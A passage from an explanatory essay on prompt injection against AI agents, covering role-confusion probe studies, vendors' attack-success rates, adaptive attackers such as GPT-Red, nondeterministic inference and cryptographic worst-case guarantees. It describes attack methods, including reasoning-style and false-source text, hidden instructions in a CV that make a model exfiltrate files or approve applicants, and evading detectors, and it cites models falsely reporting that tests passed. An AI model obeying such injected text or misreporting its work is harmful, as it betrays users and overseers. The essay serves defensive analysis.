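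The probes also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file, using the same command each time but changing how the surrounding text described the command's source. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most.

These results are evidence against the idea that a role tag creates a boundary inside the model. They don't fully fit Kariyappa and Suh's finding that a model could identify the higher-ranking instruction when asked and still disobey it. Models may sometimes misjudge a text's source and at other times judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgment. The probe experiments covered only open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models might represent roles differently.

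### Whether role confusion causes the failures

Rewriting a passage changes more than where it seems to come from. The plainer version might fail because it sounds less confident, or because it no longer resembles text the model tends to continue. Mogford, a professional red-teamer who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tried to separate these explanations in a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. The replication used one open model and 16 harmful requests, and its main effects were in the same direction as the original's.

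Mogford then left the text unchanged and altered the model's internal activity along the direction that the probe measures. With the probe reading about 0.93 for both versions of the attack, the plain version succeeded 25% of the time and the version in reasoning style 75%. This suggested that the probe was measuring a side effect. But applying the same method along a direction derived from the difference between successful and refused attacks barely changed the results either, so the method may have been too weak to affect the model's decision.

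A stronger method replaced the internal representation of the styled text with that of the plain text. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of equal size had the same effect. Mogford therefore drew no conclusion about whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Two observations suggest it may not. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and plain text lay outside what the probe measures, and the probe no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style.

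One of the paper's authors replied that the probe was meant only to measure role confusion, not to locate its cause inside the model. The author considers the experiment with the secret file better evidence, because the command never changed. The author argues that anything that varies with real tags, responds to false claims about a text's source and affects obedience must be the model's sense of role or part of it. The inference is reasonable, but it makes "role confusion" a broad category that could include several mechanisms. Developers still have evidence that style and false claims about a text's source can overcome a tag, but they don't yet know which internal feature to change.

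### Using the probes as an alarm

Ye and colleagues suggest that software could compare the role in the tag with the role the probe detects, and stop the model before it acts if the two differ. The provider would have to run this check because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

Their own results suggest that false alarms could be a problem. The user-style text that registered as user text under a tool's tag came from ordinary conversations, not attacks. Emails often contain requests written by people, so an alarm based on this signal alone could go off whenever an agent opened an inbox. Mogford's finding that the signal lost its predictive value within one style is another reason to doubt such an alarm. Attackers might also learn to evade it, as Nasr and colleagues did with external detectors by giving their search attack the detectors' confidence scores. A provider could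 keep the scores secret, but an attacker would still learn something from seeing which attempts fail.

### Developers' own figures

All the models in the 2025 study are now old, and developers report much better results for their successors. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which puts the probability of at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.5% and 5.5% on the same test. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards.

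OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a Gray Swan test that used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in the year. The estimated probability of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test but 27.0% in OpenAI's. The order of models can also change with the test. In Anthropic's test, the other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol. But OpenAI's less capable Terra and Luna models did slightly better than Sol against attacks from GPT-Red hidden in outside content. Those attacks succeeded on average 3.32% of the time against Terra, 2.94% against Luna and 3.77% against Sol,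 according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

A figure for GPT-6 Sol that circulated in October 2026 also comes from the GPT-Red test. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, credits the number to CellCog, a blog that analysed OpenAI's system card. If CellCog read the card correctly, an average of 2.87% of the attacks succeeded. The figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and because Cross dates OpenAI's report to 7 October, whereas OpenAI added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, according to its change log. OpenAI directly reports 99.79% robustness for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that 0.21% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

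The figures for Google's models come from shared tests. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, achieved the attacker's goal in every selected case against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a later Gray Swan test, attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. In the same test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic's newer benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated, so these figures don't show how much Opus 5 has improved since then.

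Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The same article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

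### The attackers behind the newest figures

The Gray Swan figures measure resistance to attacks that had already been collected. Contestants wrote OpenAI's set by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so they could not adjust their attacks to its responses. Fifteen attempts from such a collection are a weaker test than fifteen by an attacker who learns from each failure.

OpenAI uses a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, in its internal tests. It trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while completing their tasks. In a replica of an earlier contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. People did better than the search software in the 2025 study, so automated attackers seem to have improved a great deal, although the result also depends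 on how much effort the people made.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails. They said training had given meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised during the process, and only against the kinds of attack it included. OpenAI's results fit both parts of that claim. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks based on fake reasoning, similar to those in the role confusion paper. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the newer model could have learned either to recognise where text comes from or only to recognise this family of attacks.

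The same doubt applies to Astra's 0.21%, because GPT-Red was used for both training and testing. In its separate jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced no training data. It describes no such precaution for the GPT-Red injection test, though the test scenarios may have been new to the model.

OpenAI's most demanding published test was of "dots", agents based on Astra that work continuously and read incoming email. GPT-Red had details of the agent's task, its tools and its rules for asking the user's permission. It revised each email based on the agent's response to the last one, but none of its 2,638 attempts across 100 series succeeded. In another test, the agents received 16,600 malicious emails mixed with harmless ones, and no attack succeeded. These results are much better than any defence achieved in 2025, but they are for a whole agent that can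 stop and ask its user, so they don't isolate the model's ability to separate data from instructions.

Human testers found weaknesses in how dots agents handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and reports that this solved the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, which it considers acceptable because of the conditions an attacker would need to exploit them. It gives no success rate for the human testers, so it is unclear whether Astra would withstand a contest like the one in 2025, where people watched the agent's responses and revised their attacks until one succeeded.

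The figures also cover a limited range of harms. OpenAI's Gray Swan test counts theft or destruction of data, compromised systems and unauthorised payments. It would not count a recruiter's model giving an undeserved high score to a doctored CV. A low attack success rate for hidden orders is also weak evidence that a model resists false facts or forged permission.

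## Whether security needs deterministic components

Ordinary computers are not fully deterministic, and some of the most trusted programs in cryptography make random choices on purpose. Both facts complicate David C's advice that designers rely on deterministic safeguards around a language model. Many engineers share his intuition that a security control should give the same answer every time.

### Variation in ordinary computers

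Many programs do several things at once, and the result can depend on which finishes first. Suppose two people each withdraw £80 from a joint account that holds £100, at the same moment from different cash machines. If both machines read the balance before either has updated it, both pay out. Programmers call this a race condition. The same two requests might produce the right result a thousand times and then a wrong one because of a tiny delay. Attackers also cause races deliberately, for example by swapping one file for another just after a program has checked that the user may open it, and trying again until the timing works.

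Arithmetic can vary too. Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. Adding 0.4 three times in a row therefore leaves the total at 100. But if the computer first adds two of the 0.4s to each other, the total is different:

(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101

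Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

Stored data can also change without any program writing to it, because radiation sometimes flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that one kind of fast memory without error correction has 50,000 failures per billion hours, or about one every 2.3 years per device.

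In a Rowhammer attack, a program deliberately causes bit flips by accessing the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose some of their charge. This can change data the program has no permission to write. Rowhammer is a real threat, even though it gives the attacker less control than the one in Dullien's proof, who could choose almost any bit to flip.

Some processors miscalculate. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files in a database to one core, an independent unit within a processor. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0, when the right answer is 156. The software was calculating file sizes, and it skipped any file whose size came out as zero. The same core got 1.1^52 right, and the machine's logs showed no fault.

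Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of faulty processors after testing hundreds of thousands of machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's rate at about one affected machine in 1,000. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines.

Facebook's fault looked random when the program ran several threads, but it became repeatable when the engineers used only one. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a case from the Google paper in which a core's encryption was deterministic but wrong, with the same error every time. The core could decrypt its own output, but decrypting that output on other cores produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on the faulty core would therefore have passed.

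### Error correction and replication

Engineers build dependable systems from unreliable parts by adding redundancy. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote when it reads the bit. If each copy has flipped with probability q, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies have flipped:

P(wrong) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

If q is 1 in 1,000, the vote is wrong about 3 times in a million.

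Error-correcting codes need fewer spare bits. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and every data bit belongs to a different combination of groups. If one data bit flips, the check bits that no longer match identify it, and the memory controller flips it back. Dixit and colleagues cite a thousandfold reduction in errors for the fast memory, which would turn one failure every 2.3 years into one every 2,300 years.

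Replication does the same for whole calculations. Spacecraft, aircraft and cars use redundant computers. Dixit and colleagues recommend that large data centres add redundancy to their software, although every extra copy needs more machines. Data centres can also find faulty processors by running calculations with known answers, during maintenance or alongside normal work.

Redundant computers and error-correcting codes work best when faults are rare and independent. Three computers running a login page that joins user input into a database query would all delete the same table under the same injection attack, so comparing their results would not reveal the problem. A code that repairs one flipped bit in a block may not be able to repair three. Three flips in one block seldom happen by chance, but a Rowhammer attacker can try to cause them.

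Storage systems have a similar limit. They often keep a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and recalculate it when they read the data back to see whether the two match. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* describes a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives that found more than 400,000 mismatches. Checksums are good at detecting accidental changes, but an attacker who can change a file can often calculate a new checksum to match. Software designed to resist attackers therefore uses digital signatures, which nobody can produce without a secret key.

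A rate of one faulty machine in 1,000 doesn't represent a risk comparable to the lowest attack success rates that developers report for new models, though it may not sound much better. An attacker chooses the input to a language model, whereas a stranger on the internet usually can't tell which machine is faulty or choose an input that triggers the fault.

### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

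At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Horace He tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

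A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. A common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Horace He argues that this explanation is wrong for language models, because the routines that generate text normally avoid that kind of addition. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

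The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The GPU's routines divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the GPU splits the sum between two of its units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both units are already busy, so each request's numbers go to a single unit, which adds them from left to right. If a is 100, the other numbers are each 0.4, and every result is rounded to three significant digits, the small batch gives 101 and the larger one gives 100.

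The differences in a real model are much smaller and rarely change the next token. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 answers one at a time, then repeated the same requests on a busy server. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first mismatch.

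Whether this counts as nondeterminism depends on what counts as the input. The server produces the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't see or control the other requests, so that user sees the answers vary for no apparent reason.

He's solution was to make each routine add its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after He improved one routine.

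Developers of other software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. The 61.5% figure matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds. Users of vLLM, another widely used serving program, can now turn the method on with a setting, according to its documentation page *Batch invariance*.

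The slowdown can be worse on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, then recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check, and more than half of those requests never had to go back.

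CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, avoids most of the slower batch-invariant routines by filling every batch to the same size during generation, so the standard routines always divide their sums in the same way. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees the same answer only while the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same. It can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero, because it ties the random numbers used for sampling to each request.

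Developers can therefore have a repeatable model if they accept some loss of speed. Gond and colleagues say developers mostly use repeatable models for debugging and verification.

### Repeatable answers to a hidden instruction

A repeatable model would not protect the recruiter from the hidden line in the CV. In the earlier example, the line made approval 73% likely at temperature 1. At temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, approval is certain. A candidate who finds a line that works on a private copy of the model can expect the same result from the recruiter's model if the recruiter uses the same setup.

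Repeatability helps defenders investigate incidents. An engineer can run the same input again, see the same failure and check whether a fix prevents it. Without repeatability, a successful rerun might only be luck. But each result covers one exact input, and the model may respond differently if a single comma changes.

Deterministic policy checks outside the model are valuable mostly because their rules are simple enough for a developer to work out how the checks will treat every possible request. Repeatability alone wouldn't make that possible. A large neural network run with He's routines is repeatable, but nobody can work out how it will treat every possible CV.

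### The Miller–Rabin primality test

Random choices can make a program safer if the attacker can't predict them. Much of cryptography depends on large prime numbers, and programs often check whether a number is prime with the Miller–Rabin test, which relies on random choices.

Let n be the odd number under test, and write n − 1 = 2^e · d, where d is odd. The program picks a random number a between 1 and n − 1, called the base, and looks at remainders after division by n. If n is prime, then either a^d leaves a remainder of 1, or at least one of the following leaves a remainder of n − 1:

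a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(2^(e−1) · d)

If neither condition holds, n is certainly composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers. If either holds, n has passed the round but may still be composite.

Take n = 91, which is 7 × 13. Here n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, so d is 45 and e is 1. With base 2, the remainder of 2^45 divided by 91 is 57. This is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. With base 10, the remainder is 90 and the number passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases, so a random base fails to show that 91 is composite one time in five.

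Mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the bases let any given odd composite number pass. If the program picks a new base at random for each of t rounds, then for every composite n

P(n passes all t rounds) ≤ (1/4)^t

After 40 rounds the limit is (1/4)^40 = 2^−80, or about one in a million billion billion. An attacker can choose n with full knowledge of the program, but the program picks its bases afterwards. In each round, at least three-quarters of the possible bases will expose n, whichever n the attacker chose.

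The recruiter's model has no such limit. Its answer is sampled at random, but the attacker's text affects the probabilities. If a more effective line than the candidate's raised the score for "approve" to 7 while "reject" stayed at 2, approval would be more than 99% likely at temperature 1.

Repetition doesn't help the recruiter in the same way either. If the model scores the doctored CV three times and the application takes a majority vote, the probability of approval rises from 73% to 82%, because voting favours the more likely answer and the attacker has already made that the wrong one. In Miller–Rabin, a single failed round proves that a number is composite, so extra rounds can only reduce the attacker's chance of passing off a composite number as prime.

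### When the bases are predictable

*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how widely used software libraries test whether a number is prime when an attacker supplies the number. It found that several had lost the protection that random bases provide.

GMP, a library for calculations with large numbers, started its random number generator from the same state for every primality test. The bases used to test a number looked random but depended only on that number, so anyone could work them out in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite number that always passed up to 15 rounds of the test, and 15 was the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended. The test was unsafe because it was deterministic for any given number.

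Cryptlib and several other libraries picked the bases for their primality tests from a fixed list of primes. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers that pass the test with every prime on such a list, so running more rounds made no difference.

OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic, picked its bases properly but used too few of them. Its documentation gave a failure rate below 2^−80, but the library ran only two rounds by default for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. This is reasonable for a program that generates its own random numbers, because hardly any bases let a typical large composite pass. But an attacker can construct a composite that far more bases let pass. Albrecht and colleagues used numbers of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), where x is odd and both factors are prime, such as 91 (x = 3). For large numbers of this form, close to a quarter of the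 bases let the number pass, so two rounds accept it with a probability of about 1/16.

A false prime can break encryption. Many systems set up a secret key by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers work from public numbers that may come from a server. If a malicious developer makes the server send a carefully built composite instead of a prime, someone who knows how it was built may be able to work out the secret key from the traffic alone. The attack failed against OpenSSL's key exchange because it accepts only primes of a special form, which the researchers couldn't fake. They did get false primes past two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan.

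Kurt Roeckx, an OpenSSL developer, wrote in *Is this still relevant to OpenSSL?* (2018) that the paper mostly showed that the project hadn't properly documented how many rounds untrusted numbers need. He had a point, since the figure of 2^−80 was correct for random numbers. But a programmer who took it to apply to any number would have been off by a factor of about 10^23.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW primality test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with base 2 and a second kind of test. In its usual form it makes no random choices. Nobody has found a composite number that passes it, and a search has ruled out any below 2^64. But nobody has proved that none exist, and one mathematician has argued that there are probably infinitely many. So cryptographers are willing to rely on a deterministic test without a proof when long and well-directed searches have failed to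 break it. By contrast, attackers who search for text that fools a language model have usually found some.

### Guarantees for every input and averages over inputs

The two figures for OpenSSL come from different questions. Let x be an input and r the program's own random choices. A worst-case guarantee limits the failure rate for each input separately:

for every x, P_r[failure on (x, r)] ≤ ε

An average-case guarantee limits the failure rate when the inputs themselves come from some distribution D:

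P_{x from D, r}[failure on (x, r)] ≤ δ

A worst-case guarantee implies an average-case one with the same limit, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The reverse isn't true. Suppose there are a million possible CVs, and a deterministic model handles all but one of them correctly. A random CV has a one in a million chance of causing a failure. A tester who tries 10,000 random CVs has a 99% chance of missing the bad one, but an attacker who finds it can use it to succeed every time.

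Miller–Rabin with 40 random rounds has an ε of 2^−80. With OpenSSL's two rounds, δ was below 2^−80 but ε was 1/16. With GMP's predictable bases, r no longer varied, so each number either always passed or always failed, and ε was 1.

An attack success rate measured on a language model is an average over the attacks in the test and the model's random choices. It is useful for estimating the risk from attackers who resemble those in the test, but it puts no upper limit on the chance that a new text will succeed. Running the model deterministically would not provide that limit either.

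Security doesn't need every component to be deterministic. Some components have to be unpredictable, such as the generator that makes secret keys, because a generator that gave every user the same key would protect nobody. When a component makes random choices, cryptographers require a limit on its probability of failure that holds for every input an attacker can choose, and randomness that the attacker can neither predict nor influence. Developers can sometimes prove such a limit for a small parser or a policy check, but nobody has proved one for a model that reads free text.

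### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate may still be acceptable, depending on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, all the attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

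Albrecht and colleagues point out that an application that silently rejects bad numbers lets an attacker keep sending new ones. If each attempt has a 1/16 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 64%. Against 40 properly random rounds, the chance that even one of a billion attempts succeeds is below one in a thousand trillion. A defense can withstand a great many attempts if each has a very small chance of success, but not if each has a 1% chance.

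Attempts on a language model usually aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. If the model is perfectly repeatable, sending the same text 100 times is no better than sending it once. An average of 1% could also mean that a particular attack always works on one system in 100 and never on the other 99, so repeating it doesn't help. In the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100, while the formula would give 99%, so some of the test cases were evidently much harder than others.

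An attacker who adapts can do much better than the formula predicts. The exact probability of at least one success, whether or not the attempts are independent, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the first attempt succeeds, and each later p is the probability that an attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose an attacker starts at 1% and learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt. After ten attempts the probability of success is 43%, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing. Miller–Rabin with fresh random bases doesn't give the attacker this opportunity, because no p can exceed the limit however much they learn.

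An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If a text works on 1% of email assistants, sending it to 10,000 of them should compromise about 100. This estimate holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because expected values add.

A bank accepts a small chance that a thief will guess a card's PIN, and keeps it small by limiting the number of guesses. A thief who gets three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it before the bank blocks the card. The developer of an email assistant could similarly block senders after a failed injection, but the assistant would have to detect the attempt, and the attacker could continue from a new address.

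## Whether to build software around instruction-following models

Companies build software on language models largely because the models can do work that conventional software can't. They usually do so without knowing how often attacks will succeed or how much they will cost. A bank, by contrast, can set a sensible limit on PIN guesses because it knows how many PINs there are and roughly what a stolen card costs it.

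### Programs written in English

In the 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, divided software into three kinds. Software 1.0 is code that people write. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which programmers shape by choosing training data. Software 3.0 is a prompt, which Karpathy regards as a program in English. To judge whether a review is positive or negative, for example, a programmer could write rules in Python, train a network on labelled reviews, or ask a language model.

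Prompts are most useful for input that nobody can specify in advance. A user might upload a photo of a crumpled Hungarian receipt with a tip added in pen, and rules written for the ten most common layouts would not cover it. Karpathy saw something similar at Tesla. As the neural network grew, it took over tasks such as combining images from different cameras, and his team deleted much of the code that had done them.

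Programming in English also lets more people write software. Karpathy made a basic iPhone app in a day without knowing Swift, the app's programming language. In a letter answering the US government's questions about agent security, Anthropic (2026) describes lawyers on its staff writing evaluation scripts and policy researchers building data pipelines. It also reports that productivity rose roughly two to three times in a year, though that figure comes from its own research on its staff.

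Another of Karpathy's apps, MenuGen, makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. It worked on his laptop within hours, but he needed another week to add logins and payments and put it online. Mistakes in logins and payments can hurt customers, so someone who can now build a working demo may still be far from a program that is safe to release.

If a prompt is a program, anyone whose words reach the prompt can add to the program. Mint, an Indian newspaper, makes this point, tracing a systemic weakness to the promise of programming in plain English. Karpathy himself calls the models gullible and warns that they may leak data.

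### Tolerances and fallible staff

In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Martin Fowler (2025) thinks programmers may have to accept uncertainty, as other engineers always have. He points out that a structural engineer adds a margin for factors she can't measure, and that process engineers plan for workers who are forgetful or careless. He suggests asking a model for any number at least three times to see how much the answers vary, and says nobody should ask a model to calculate something that ordinary code can calculate.

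Tolerances help less against attackers. An engineer can estimate how hard the wind will blow, but an attacker looks for the weakest point. If someone has doctored a receipt, a model might give the attacker's figure all three times. Fowler doesn't claim otherwise, and the same article warns about prompt injection.

People who can be deceived are a closer comparison, and the companies that sell agents make it themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a type of social engineering (manipulating people into acting against their own or their employer's interests). In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expected to work on the problem for years. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* compares prompt injection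 with phishing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that engineers can't solve the problem and move on.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and others will make threats. The employer expects the worker to be fooled occasionally, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would place on a person in the same job and to build those.

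ChatGPT has a control of this kind, called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects such a transfer, the software either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in presenting prompt injection as a risk that customers can manage. But they don't advise customers to rely on the model's judgement alone. A refund cap still applies after a shopper has deceived the worker or agent handling the refund, which is why critics of language models recommend similar limits.

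### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected in the late 1970s to programming in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he accepts that a machine that understood Dutch or English would take over some of the programmer's work. But he argues that this would not necessarily make the programmer's life easier, because communicating with the machine also takes work, and a badly chosen interface can add work for both person and machine. Engineers had therefore come to prefer narrow interfaces, which allow only a few well-defined kinds of message.

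Dijkstra regarded formal symbols as a privilege because a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He thought it a great improvement that programming languages had turned many silly mistakes into error messages, where earlier machines had returned wrong answers. He thought ordinary language felt natural because people could easily use it to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

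Anthropic gives an example that fits this argument, although it doesn't mention Dijkstra. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In a database query, the user would have to choose between AND and OR. They can write the request in English without noticing that choice, and the agent returns no error message.

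Dijkstra also predicted, from what he called a gut feeling, that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. They took decades to make, but millions of people now use them with little trouble, so he underestimated how useful an imprecise interface could be. His argument about hidden ambiguity is still sound, particularly for commands that delete files or move money.

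Ambiguity also makes such software hard to test, as it did with the recruiter's model. A tester can check a £150 limit on hotel bills by trying amounts just above and below it, but if the instruction is to approve reasonable expenses, the tester has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

Even when the rule is clear, a system that succeeds on ordinary cases may fail on others. Karpathy recalls models that solved hard problems but insisted that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. Newer models may not make that mistake, but few testers would have thought to look for it. He also describes a flawless half-hour ride in a self-driving car in 2013, which convinced him that such cars were about to arrive, but engineers were still working on the problem twelve years later.

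### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. People and models can both be deceived, but employers rely on several things that make deceiving staff harder or less damaging.

Employees are accountable for what they do. Fowler notes that models often report that all tests have passed when some have failed, and he wonders how soon HR would get involved if a junior engineer did that. A model can't lose its job or face prosecution, so responsibility has to fall on people. *Agentic AI and Security* places it on the developer, just as a head chef answers for a dish that a junior cook ruined. In *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides it among the companies that develop models, those that deploy them, and users. Dividing responsibility could leave nobody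 with a strong reason to check a particular payment. Accountability also mostly deters dishonest employees and does less to prevent mistakes by an honest clerk who believes a convincing lie.

A second difference is memory. A clerk who has paid one fake invoice will probably look harder at the next and warn colleagues. A language model's weights stay the same after each conversation, so Karpathy compares it to a person who can't form new memories. But a developer can retrain it. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser in 2025, OpenAI trained a more resistant model and gave it to every Atlas user. No employer could teach all its staff a lesson that quickly. But a company using the model has to wait for OpenAI to learn of an attack and release the fix.

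A developer can also give an agent stored notes that it reads in later conversations. Anthropic warns in its letter that an attacker may be able to plant false information in these notes. The agent may then act on that information weeks after any software that scans incoming text has checked it.

The third difference is how much time and risk each attempt involves. A criminal who phones a finance department has to spend time on every call and may arouse suspicion. Software can rehearse an attack on a model with little of either, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine agent. The attacker that OpenAI used on Atlas could also read the simulated agent's reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so their rehearsals are less informative.

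Anthropic's letter says that most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware than they would from attacking agents. Anthropic expects this to change as companies give agents access to more valuable data and let them take more consequential actions.

Phishing also has to work on people who differ from each other, and an email that fools one accountant may look absurd to the next. Companies' systems differ much less when they use the same model with similar prompts, so an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the others. Karpathy uses the term "intelligence brownout" for what happens when the leading models go offline and many people can't work. A shared weakness could likewise expose many companies at once, although a single update could also protect them all.

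### Three ways to process an expense claim

The risk also depends on the job the developer gives the model. Suppose a company reimburses employees for hotels, up to £150 a night. The attacker might be an employee who adds a hidden line to a receipt, or an outsider who gets a doctored receipt into an honest employee's claim.

In the most cautious design, a model writes a conventional program once. Someone in the finance department describes the rules, the model writes the code, and a programmer reviews and tests it. Employees then type the hotel, dates and amount into a form, and the program applies the cap and pays the account in the payroll records. An instruction hidden on a receipt has no effect because no model reads it. An employee can still type a false amount or exploit a bug, as with any other program.

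This design uses English to produce a formal program. Dijkstra thought humanity would need a few thousand years to get to one if it had to start from ordinary language alone. The company still needs someone who can read the result. According to Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, software developers at a retreat found that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck. Karpathy works in small steps because a model can produce a thousand lines instantly, but he still has to make sure they contain no bugs or security problems. The lawyers and designers who gain most from programming in English are often least able to do that review.

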